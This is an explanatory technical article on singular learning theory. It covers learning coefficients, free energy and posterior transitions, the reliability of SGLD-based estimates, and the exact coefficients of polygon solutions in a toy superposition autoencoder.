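# Measured learning coefficients of competing solutions in toy models of superposition and in-context regression

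## Loss, learning coefficients and the free energy formula

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that summarizes the network's errors on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights reach a low loss, and they can work in different ways. For example, the same network may fit its data by storing individual cases or by applying a general rule. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students, compares such solutions by their loss and their learning coefficient, which measures how much of the space of possible weights lies close to a solution. From these two numbers and the amount of data, we can estimate which solution Bayesian learning favors.

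Researchers have measured the learning coefficients of competing solutions in two small, well-understood systems. The first is a toy autoencoder, which compresses several input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the features as the corners of a polygon. The second is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that solves regression problems from a handful of examples. It can do this with ridge regression, a general statistical method, or with a memorized list of the tasks in its training data.

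### Solutions as regions of weight space

A network with d weights corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space, and the loss gives every point a height. A solution is a low point together with its surroundings. For the toy autoencoder, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) covers the weight space with a finite number of regions, each with its own point of lowest loss in its interior, and calls these regions phases. Later work, such as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), calls them internal models.

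Bayesian learning does not pick out a single point. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the weights w before any data arrive. After n samples the posterior replaces the prior, with a density proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

Here Lₙ(w), the loss on the n samples, is the average negative log probability that the network with weights w gives to each sample. For a network that predicts numbers with Gaussian noise, this is the squared error up to a scale factor and a constant. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole distribution the samples are drawn from.

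The posterior mass of a region is the integral of this density over the region. Saying that the posterior favors one region over another means only that the first has more mass. A region can have a large mass because its best point fits the data very well, or because many of its points fit nearly as well as the best one. The loss measures how well the best point fits, but a second quantity is needed to measure how many points fit nearly as well.

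### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define that quantity as follows. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ a · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

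for some positive constant a. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many nearly optimal weights remain even at a strict tolerance. One can also read λ in bits: when m is 1, halving a small tolerance takes about λ more bits to specify the set of acceptable weights within the ball. This is the sense in which a solution with a lower coefficient is simpler.

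Three losses with two weights each, on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, show how the exponent behaves.

If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with excess loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

If the excess loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect. The acceptable weights form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so the area is 4√ε and λ = 1/2.

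For w₁²w₂² the condition becomes |w₁w₂| < √ε, which gives a cross-shaped neighborhood of the two axes. Each quadrant has area √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so the total area is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the leading term now has a factor of log(1/ε), so m = 2.

| Excess loss | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 1 | 1 |
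| w₁² | 0.040 | 0.0040 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.224 | 0.032 | 1/2 | 2 |

When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99 percent of its area, the strip 90 percent, and the cross about 86 percent. The cross loses slightly less than the strip because of the logarithm.

For harder cases, Lau and colleagues use a general recipe from Watanabe. One changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … and volumes are multiplied by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · …. The coefficient is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all the coordinate patches needed, and m is the number of ratios in one patch that tie for smallest. The loss w₁²w₂² already has the right form, and both its ratios are 1/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the smallest ratio is 1/4, from the second weight. For w₁² + w₂², polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and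 introduce a volume factor r, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

The learning coefficient λ can be read as half the effective number of parameters. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, where each parameter setting gives a different distribution and the loss is a bowl around one best point, λ equals d/2. If only some directions affect the loss, λ is correspondingly smaller. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who co-authored the main studies of both systems, gave Filan an example in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a model has ten weights and its loss is a sum of eight squares, two directions are free and the coefficient is 8/2 = 4. This reading is looser for w₁²w₂², whose coefficient corresponds to one effective parameter even though the loss depends on both weights. At the crossing point, either weight can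 move alone without changing the loss, but moving both changes it.

Unlike a parameter count, the learning coefficient λ also depends on the data distribution, since the data determine which changes of the weights affect the loss. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, whereas the prefactor a, which includes the curvature when the minimum is an ordinary bowl, can change.

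### From volume to free energy

The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) over the region. This integral is the region's unnormalized posterior mass, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass.

A short argument connects F to the volume. Replace the sample loss by the population loss for the moment, and split off the factor exp(−nL(w*)) that belongs to the best point. What remains is an integral of exp(−n × excess loss). This factor is close to 1 where the excess loss is far below 1/n, and negligible where it is many times 1/n. So the integral measures, roughly, the volume of weights with excess loss below 1/n, which is a · n^(−λ) when m is 1. Minus the logarithm of the whole is nL(w*) + λ log n − log a. (Doing the integral exactly adds a term that depends on λ but not on n.)

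With real samples the loss surface is itself random, and the proof is much harder. Watanabe's theorem, in the local form that Lau and colleagues give, reads

F = n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

The free energy formula holds under two conditions. The minimum w* must be at least as degenerate as any equally good point near it, and the variation of the log-likelihood ratio must stay controlled near w*, which is called relatively finite variance. The variance condition holds automatically when some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for experiments on real data.

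In an ordinary model with d parameters the second term is (d/2) log n. Every parameter costs half a log n, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, puts it, and the theorem puts λ in the place of d/2. For practical comparisons Chen and colleagues shorten the formula to

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

The constant c includes the prior density at the solution and the prefactor of the volume. Chen and colleagues also include the log log n term and the bounded random term, and treat c as fixed, although log log n does grow very slowly. The prior can matter a good deal. Under a standard normal prior, c contains half the squared length of the weight vector, so a solution whose squared length is greater by 6 has a free energy higher by 3 and a posterior mass smaller by a factor of about 20. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise notes that the prior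 enters only through constant-order terms, which can be significant when n is low.

### Two solutions and the critical sample size

Suppose now that a simple solution has loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁, and that a more accurate but more complex one has a lower loss L₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Subtracting their free energies gives

F₁ − F₂ = n(L₁ − L₂) − (λ₂ − λ₁) log n + (c₁ − c₂).

The simple solution holds more posterior mass while this difference is negative. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so with enough data the accurate solution always overtakes. The sample size at which the two masses are equal is the critical sample size, and the swap is a posterior transition. With equal constants it lies where

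n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂).

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a coefficient gap of 2, the right-hand side is 200 and the solution is n of about 1,460. (The equation has another root just above n = 1, where the large-n approximation is not valid.) The simple solution has about 3,700 times the posterior mass of the accurate one at n = 100, and still 45 times at n = 1,000. By n = 2,000 the accurate solution is ahead by a factor of 120. With gaps of this size, the odds go from ten to one in favor of the simple solution to ten to one against it between roughly 1,190 and 1,720 samples, which is a considerable width for a transition often described as a jump.

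The critical sample size depends on the constant terms. If the accurate solution has longer weights and its constant is higher by 3, the critical sample size rises to about 1,800; if its constant is lower by 3, it falls to about 1,100. Random variation between datasets has an effect of similar size, because the theorem uses the loss on the actual samples. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the version with the population loss only for the average over datasets. If the difference between the two solutions' losses on a single sample has a standard deviation of, say, 0.1, the total difference over 1,460 samples has a standard deviation of about 4 across datasets, so a predicted critical sample size is the middle of a range.

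If one solution has both the higher loss and the higher coefficient, both terms count against it at every n, and only the constants can help it. With the gaps still at 0.01 in loss and 2 in the coefficient, an advantage of 5 in the constant, which multiplies its mass by almost 150, keeps it ahead only up to n = 11. The formula shouldn't be trusted at such small sample sizes anyway. When two solutions have exactly equal loss, no amount of data reverses the order set by the coefficients, and the mass ratio grows as n to the power of the coefficient gap. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on steering what networks learn, uses λ to determine which algorithm the posterior favors among solutions of equal loss.

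Watanabe calls this internal model selection, because it compares regions of a single model the way statisticians compare separate models. With more than two regions, the one with the smallest nL + λ log n + c dominates. Chen and colleagues show that in a chain of transitions with equal constants, each step must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the step before. When loss is plotted against the learning coefficient, the solutions that dominate in turn therefore lie on a falling curve that flattens as the coefficient grows. A solution above that curve can come to hold more of the posterior than some other solutions, but it never holds the largest share.

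All of this applies a formula for large n at finite values of n. Chen and colleagues say theory alone may not settle whether that is legitimate for a given system, so they sampled the posterior to find out.

### Posterior transitions and training transitions

In practice, networks learn by gradient training rather than Bayesian updating. Training starts from one set of parameters and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, computing each step from a few examples. A training transition, which Chen and colleagues call dynamical, is a move from near one solution to near another. It usually appears as a drop in the loss between two plateaus.

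A posterior transition happens as the sample size n grows, whereas a training transition happens as the number of steps grows. The free energy formula has no term for the number of steps, and if training makes thousands of passes over the same 1,000 examples, the posterior for those examples does not change. When training draws new examples at every step, the number of examples seen does grow with the number of steps, which makes it tempting to treat the two transitions as analogous. Murfet told Filan that one might expect similar behavior in both cases and then check for it, but that there is currently no rigorous theoretical justification for inferring one from the other.

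For each system, we therefore need to ask separately where the posterior mass lies at a given n, where gradient training ends, and which solutions it passes on the way, because the answers can differ. Two regions may swap rank in posterior mass even though a high loss barrier keeps gradient training from ever crossing between them. Training can also move to a solution with both lower loss and a lower coefficient, a step that has no posterior counterpart unless the constants produce one. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that posterior transitions underlie the training transitions seen in neural networks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), who studied the regression system in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, are more guarded. They suppose that some still unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection" governs training,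 with loss and coefficient as leading factors.

Evidence for a link is so far empirical, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes, and an attempt to quantify the link had little success. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the difference in free energy between two solutions predicts how long training takes to move from one to the other. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Of these, 168 memorized for a long period before reaching a general solution. Their waiting times varied with the free energy difference in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. The same test on the toy autoencoder was inconclusive. These results are perhaps unsurprising, because the hypothesis comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends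 on the height of the barrier between two states, but the free energy formula describes only the states. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

The learning coefficient is also hard to define at the solutions that training passes through. The volume V(ε) makes sense at a local minimum, but a plateau in the loss may be a saddle, a flat point from which the loss decreases in some directions. At a saddle, the set of weights with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to nothing as ε goes to zero. Levine lists the right replacement for the learning coefficient at a saddle as an open problem, even for linear networks, although the numerical estimator still returns a number there.

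## How the coefficient is estimated and how far to trust it

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few families of models, because each family needs its own change of coordinates. For other networks, researchers sample weights near a solution and measure how much higher the loss is there on average. Lau and colleagues proposed the estimator that the studies of both toy systems use:

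λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the sampled weights − Lₙ(w*)).

The hat marks an estimated coefficient, as opposed to the exact λ. The number β, called the inverse temperature, is usually 1/log n. The samples come from a modified posterior centered on the solution w*, with density proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²).

The first term in the exponent favors weights with low loss. The second pulls the samples toward w*, and γ sets the strength of the pull.

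We can see why this gives λ by leaving out the pull and writing t for nβ. The integral of exp(−t × excess loss) shrinks like t^(−λ) as t grows, by the volume argument behind the free energy formula. The average excess loss under this density is minus the derivative of the logarithm of that integral with respect to t, which is λ/t, so multiplying by t gives λ. This argument works for any large t. The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe. At that value, the average of nLₙ(w) is about nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, which matches the two leading terms of the free energy.

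### The estimate for a quadratic bowl

Suppose the excess loss is ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²), a bowl in d dimensions with curvatures h₁ to h_d. Without the pull, the sampling density is Gaussian and the weight wᵢ has variance 1/(nβhᵢ), so the average of ½hᵢwᵢ² is 1/(2nβ), whatever the curvature. Summing over the d directions and multiplying by nβ gives d/2, the exact coefficient.

With the pull, the variance falls to 1/(nβhᵢ + γ), and direction i contributes

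½ · nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ).

For n = 1,000, nβ is about 145. With γ = 1, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.497 to the estimate and a direction of curvature 0.01 contributes 0.296. With γ = 100, the contributions drop to 0.296 and 0.007. A strong pull (large γ) makes shallow directions look flat and lowers the estimate, but a weak pull may let the samples escape into a different solution. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the compromise as a sampled region that covers the minimum but leaves out its neighbors. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when sampling runs into problems, although they used 100 for a small language model.

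### Sampling by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Drawing exact samples from this density is impractical for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary gradient training with noise added. A chain starts at w*. At every step the algorithm draws a small batch B of training examples, records the loss on it, and changes the weights by

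Δw = −(ε/2) · nβ · ∇L_B(w) + (ε/2) · γ · (w* − w) + noise.

The first term is a gradient step toward lower loss, and the second is a pull back toward the starting point. The noise adds an independent Gaussian number with variance ε to each weight. Without it, a chain that starts at a minimum would hardly move. The step size ε scales the two terms and the noise together, so for small ε the visited weights approximately follow the intended density. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the noise, and a smaller β lets the chain spread to weights with higher loss.

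The excess loss is zero at the start of the chain, so the first recorded losses are too low. Researchers discard this initial stretch, called the burn-in, and average the rest. They usually run several chains with different random noise and average the results. The spread between chains shows the random error, but averaging cannot remove a bias that all chains share.

Using small batches saves most of the computation but loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* acknowledges. Lau and colleagues tested the effect of this using a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, SGLD gave about the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses all the data at each step and corrects its numerical errors.

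In their experience, the step size matters most. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates its effect for a single weight u with loss u², where the exact coefficient is 0.5. If each gradient step moves the weight 10 percent of the way to the minimum, a fully settled chain gives an estimate of 0.526, and at 20 percent it gives 0.556. Cai's simulated chains gave 0.528 and 0.555. The estimate grows without bound as the step approaches 200 percent, where the weight lands as far past the minimum as it started from it.

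Small steps cause the opposite error, because the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others. Suppose each step moves the chain 10 percent of the way back to the bottom of a bowl in the steepest direction, and another direction has a thousandth of that curvature. Without a pull toward the starting point, the shallow direction reaches only 18 percent of its full contribution after 1,000 steps, and 86 percent after 10,000. The loss rises so slowly that the chain can look settled. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slight upward slope in the recorded loss can mean a serious underestimate. To check the step size, they compute the probability that an exact sampler would have accepted each proposed step, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95.

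### Checks against known coefficients

Most tests use deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network always computes a linear map, and many different weights produce the same map, so its minima are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024.

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million, with 54 to 100 networks per class. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth of each. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at minima built by hand and at minima found by training. This comparison excludes some chains that diverged and gave no estimate.

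The reference values in this test also have a weakness, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all of a network's best solutions, whereas the tested solutions were picked at random. For example, in a network of two 2×2 matrices whose product should be zero, the coefficient is 3/2 if both matrices are zero. If the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, the loss is a quadratic bowl in the four entries of the first, and the coefficient is 2. Both solutions fit perfectly, so a correct estimate can lie above the reference value. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the reference value is only a lower bound.

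Their own benchmark uses points whose exact coefficients they can calculate. Some are the most degenerate minima of a network, and others are generic minima, which are usually less degenerate. They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size of each weight to the recent size of its gradients, while SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum. In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where they could test both kinds of point, the errors followed this pattern:

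| Sampler | Most degenerate minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, widely scattered | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | about right, more scattered | about right |

Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why the adaptive samplers give high values at generic minima. In larger networks they could test only the most degenerate points, where the adaptive samplers did best. With 10 million weights, plain SGLD reached an average error near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs failed numerically. A bad step size is easy to notice with RMSPropSGLD, because the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum. Plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without warning. On a four-layer language model, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training across a range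 of step sizes, and plain SGLD did not. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* already uses an adaptive sampler of this type.

The SGLD estimator's success on deep linear networks does not guarantee that it will work on other models. In deep linear networks the coefficient always equals half the number of independent constraints that a perfect fit places on the weights near the point. In other models it can be lower than that. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a perfect fit requires only that one of the weights be zero. This single constraint would suggest a coefficient of 1/2, but the coefficient at the origin is 1/4. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact coefficients for further cases and suggests running the estimator on them.

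There is also no proof that the sampler works in such models. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence theorems for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the origin. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than that when there are two or more layers. If the chain moves far from the origin, the resulting correction is even larger, and the chain can diverge. They regard why sampling works near a minimum as an open theoretical problem.

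### Lakkapragada's scaling experiments

Lakkapragada tested whether the estimate grows with the difficulty of a problem as theory predicts, using SGLD chains of 2,000 steps with γ = 1. The clearest comparison comes from networks that multiply a 100-dimensional input by two matrices with r hidden units between them. A 100×100 matrix of rank r has r(200 − r) free parameters, and the predicted coefficient is half that, 100r − 0.5r². The measured values fit the curve 87.3r − 0.429r², which has the predicted shape but is 11 to 13 percent too low. At r = 50 the fit gives about 3,290 instead of 3,750, and at r = 100 about 4,440 instead of 5,000.

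The estimates departed further from theory for polynomials. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to 500 data points, with degrees from 1 to 1,000 and inputs restricted to an interval around zero. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and each choice of coefficients gives a different function, so the learning coefficient should be about d/2. The estimates were lower, and they fell further as the interval narrowed. He suggests that the restricted inputs make the model singular because different polynomials could agree on the interval. But two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so they cannot agree on a whole interval.

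A simpler explanation, based on the bowl formula, is that the low estimates probably reflect the experiment's settings more than any property of polynomials. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x⁵ is never larger than 1/32, so changing its coefficient barely affects the squared error. With n = 500, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, that coefficient alone contributes about 0.007 to the estimate instead of 0.5. For inputs between −1 and 1, it contributes 0.47. The dataset's 500 points can also constrain at most 500 directions, so even perfect sampling cannot give an estimate above 250, while the theoretical value at degree 1,000 is about 500.

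In a third experiment, nonlinear autoencoders compressed 100-dimensional data that varied in only r dimensions. The estimate rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998). These networks have no exact values to compare against, so the result shows that the estimate responds regularly to the data but cannot confirm that the estimate's size is correct.

### Negative estimates and errors in the reference loss

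A learning coefficient is never negative, but an estimate is negative whenever the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the starting point. This happens most easily when the starting point is not a minimum. Cai works out the case of a loss that is simply a slope with gradient g. In the notation used here, the estimate is

−(nβ)² · |g|² / γ.

With nβ = 145 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 contributes −2.1 to the estimate, enough to cancel the whole coefficient of a small model.

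Cai also followed five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. After the first pass through the data, the usual estimate averaged −3,161, and it stayed negative until about the eighth pass. Measuring the rise from a different reference loss avoids negative values, but the result depends on the reference. After the first pass, using the lowest loss along the chain gave 235, while using the lowest loss found around the fully trained network gave 4,322. Between passes 40 and 100, the usual estimate rose from 253 to 373, while both alternatives fell. Estimates during training therefore need more caution than estimates at its end, especially early on, when the loss is still falling quickly.

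Negative estimates can also occur at a true minimum, as they do for some variants of the 4-gon in the toy autoencoder. Lau and colleagues attribute them to chains that move into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the minimum, but shorter chains may explore too little and a strong pull can hide the shape of the loss. At very degenerate minima, even small errors of this kind can make the estimate negative, because the true rise in loss is small. Noise in the reference loss has a similar effect, because the estimator multiplies it by nβ. For n = 1,000,000, an error of 0.0001 in Lₙ(w*) shifts the estimate by about 7.

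One error remains even with perfect sampling. For the loss u²v², which has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2, Cai calculates that perfect sampling would give an estimate of only 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. The gap shrinks logarithmically as nβ grows, so Cai's formula still gives only about 0.46 at nβ = 100,000,000. The most degenerate points in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark also have multiplicities above 1, so this effect may contribute to the low values from plain SGLD, but it can't fully explain them, since it would affect the other samplers equally.

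To avoid the reference loss, Cai builds on a method that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which estimates λ as (nβ)² times the variance of the loss over the sampled weights. For a bowl this also gives d/2. However, noise from small batches adds to the variance, and in a test with a true value of 0.5 the uncorrected version gave 6.8. Cai's correction evaluates each sampled set of weights on several batches and subtracts the noise, which brought the estimate down to 0.58. On a slope, the variance estimator gives the usual estimate with the opposite sign. The negative values become positive, but they still aren't learning coefficients, and Cai doesn't claim that they are.

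*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume of the region around a solution. This needs fewer samples and does not require a minimum, but it gives the volume at only one chosen tolerance, not the exponent λ.

### Trusting the order and trusting the values

Many uses of the estimator need only the order of the coefficients. For image classifiers, where no exact values exist, Lau and colleagues keep the sampling settings fixed and compare estimates with each other. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often two estimates fall in the same order as the exact values. Adaptive samplers gave the correct order over a wider range of step sizes than other samplers, including steps too small to give accurate values. However, the test compared networks of very different widths and depths, and two solutions of one small network may have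 coefficients that differ by less than the error of the estimate.

Settings can also affect the order of the estimates. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) estimates coefficients for single parts of a transformer, with nβ set to 1.77. At that value, the average excess loss of the samples is more than half the estimate, far above the small tolerances in the definition of λ. For single attention heads (one kind of transformer component), the reported averages include the 100 burn-in updates as well as the 60 that follow. These estimates may still be usable for ranking heads against each other, but comparing a head with a whole layer is harder to justify because the two use different step sizes and pulls.

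Even when the estimates rank the solutions correctly, a lower coefficient means only that a solution is simpler for a given network. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/16 when the lookup table is the correct answer and 1/2 when the simple function is.

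The critical sample size depends on the difference between two coefficients, so their values matter as well as their order. If both estimates are 12 percent too low, as in Lakkapragada's linear networks, their order is unaffected but their difference is also 12 percent too low. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a true coefficient gap of 2, this error lowers the predicted critical sample size from about 1,460 to about 1,260.

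The errors in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark instead exaggerate the difference between solutions' coefficients. Within one network, the more degenerate solution has the lower coefficient. Plain SGLD underestimates the coefficients of the most degenerate minima, and the adaptive samplers overestimate those of the generic ones. If the same pattern holds for polygons or in-context regression, a critical sample size computed from estimates would be too large.

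## The polygon solutions of the toy autoencoder and their exact coefficients

Chen and colleagues derived exact learning coefficients for several solutions of the toy autoencoder, so those solutions can be compared without a sampler. Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, all five features formed a pentagon.

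Chen and colleagues study the limiting case, where exactly one feature is active in each input, and they treat all features as equally important.

### The network and its loss

An input x has c entries, one per feature. To draw an input, one picks a feature at random, gives it a random value μ between 0 and 1, and sets all the others to zero. The network computes

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and c columns and compresses the input to two numbers. Its transpose Wᵀ expands them back to c numbers, b adds one bias per feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The model has 3c parameters, 2c in W and c in b.

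Column i of W is a vector Wᵢ in the plane, and this vector represents feature i. When feature i is active with value μ, the two hidden numbers are μWᵢ, and output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). Output i should then equal μ and every other output should be zero. Averaging the squared error over all inputs gives the loss

L = (1/c) · [ Σᵢ ∫ (μ − ReLU(μ|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² dμ + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)² dμ ],

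with each integral running from 0 to 1. The first sum measures how badly the network reconstructs the active feature. The second measures interference, the false signals at the outputs of inactive features. Only the lengths of the vectors, the angles between them and the biases enter the formula, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged.

L here is the plain squared error. Under Chen and colleagues' Gaussian model, the negative log probability would be L/2 plus a constant. The factor of 1/2 does not affect learning coefficients, but it rescales the sample sizes at which the preferred solution changes.

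Without the ReLU, all outputs would lie in a single plane, and the network could reconstruct at most two features exactly. The ReLU removes this limit by setting negative interference to zero, so two features can share one line by pointing in opposite directions. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a ReLU output can recover two sparse features from one dimension almost perfectly, while the best linear output explains only half of their variance.

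### How the vectors form polygons

Two such opposite pairs at right angles make a square, the 4-gon. Its vectors have length 1 and its biases are zero. Each vector's dot product is 1 with itself, 0 with either neighbor, and −1 with the opposite vector, so the network reconstructs all four features exactly and, for c = 4, has zero loss.

A fifth vector causes interference, because at least two of any five vectors in a plane are less than 90 degrees apart. A negative bias can suppress small positive signals, and longer vectors partly offset the resulting reduction in the active feature's output. In the 5-gon, every vector has length 1.17046 and every bias is −0.28230. If a feature is active with value μ, its own output is 1.370μ − 0.282 and each neighbor's output is 0.423μ − 0.282, with negative values set to zero. The feature's own output is therefore zero until μ passes 0.21, and the neighbors'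 outputs are zero until μ passes 0.67, then rise to 0.14 at μ = 1. The other two vectors are 144 degrees away, so their outputs are always zero.

| Solution | Length of each vector | Bias | Own output is zero below μ = | Neighbor's output at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-gon | 1.17046 | −0.28230 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 6-gon | 1.32053 | −0.61814 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

These polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning that the gradient is zero there and gradient training slows down or stops nearby. Symmetry explains most of this. Rotating a regular polygon by one corner and renumbering the features gives back the same polygon, so the gradient must act on every corner in the same way. Mirror symmetry means that the gradient cannot move a corner sideways. It can then only change all the lengths together or all the biases together, so the common length and the common bias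 need to satisfy just two equations. Chen and colleagues derive two such equations by differentiating the loss directly, and solve them numerically. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which uses the toy network to test a method for splitting networks into simpler parts, also notes that the columns of W can form regular polygons for certain network sizes.

### Unrepresented features and dead corners

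A k-gon can also exist in a network with more than k features. The remaining columns of W are then zero and their biases negative, so the corresponding outputs are always zero. Each unrepresented feature is active in one input out of c, and the average of μ² is 1/3, so it adds 1/(3c) to the loss. The loss of a plain k-gon is therefore

L = (Sₖ + c − k) / (3c),

where Sₖ depends only on the polygon. Chen and colleagues' values are 0.23738 for the 5-gon, 0.86746 for the 6-gon, 1.74870 for the 7-gon and 2.77311 for the 8-gon. For the 4-gon it is zero.

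Leaving a feature out adds 1 to the numerator. Including it as a new corner adds 0.24 going from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, 0.63 from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, 0.88 from the 6-gon to the 7-gon, and 1.02 from the 7-gon to the 8-gon. With eight features, the 8-gon therefore has a slightly higher loss (0.1155) than the 7-gon that leaves one feature out (0.1145). *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which also gives all features equal importance, likewise notes that some features may remain unrepresented at the loss minimum.

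The network can lower its loss slightly by giving an unrepresented feature a positive bias. The output for that feature is then the same for every input, and the best constant is the feature's average value. The feature is active in a fraction 1/c of inputs and averages 1/2 when active, so the best bias is 1/(2c), which lowers the loss by 1/(4c²). A superscript plus marks each such bias. For c = 6, the 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon whose sixth feature has a bias of 1/12, which lowers the loss by 0.0069.

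The 4-gon also has variants with dead corners. A corner is dead if its bias is so negative that its output is zero for every input. This happens when the squared length of its vector is smaller than the size of the negative bias. A superscript minus marks each dead corner, so the 4⁺⁻-gon has one positive bias and one dead corner. Each dead corner adds 1/(3c) to the loss, as an unrepresented feature does. If all four corners are dead and no bias is positive, the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1/3.

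For c = 6, a 4-gon can have zero to four dead corners and zero to two positive biases, which makes 15 variants. Together with the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, they form the 18 families in Chen and colleagues' catalog.

### Counting free directions

Chen and colleagues give exact coefficients for the three solutions with the lowest loss when c = 6.

| Solution | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
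| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

All three coefficients follow from counting the directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, the only such direction is rotating all the vectors together. Moving in any of the other 17 directions raises the loss, so the coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5.

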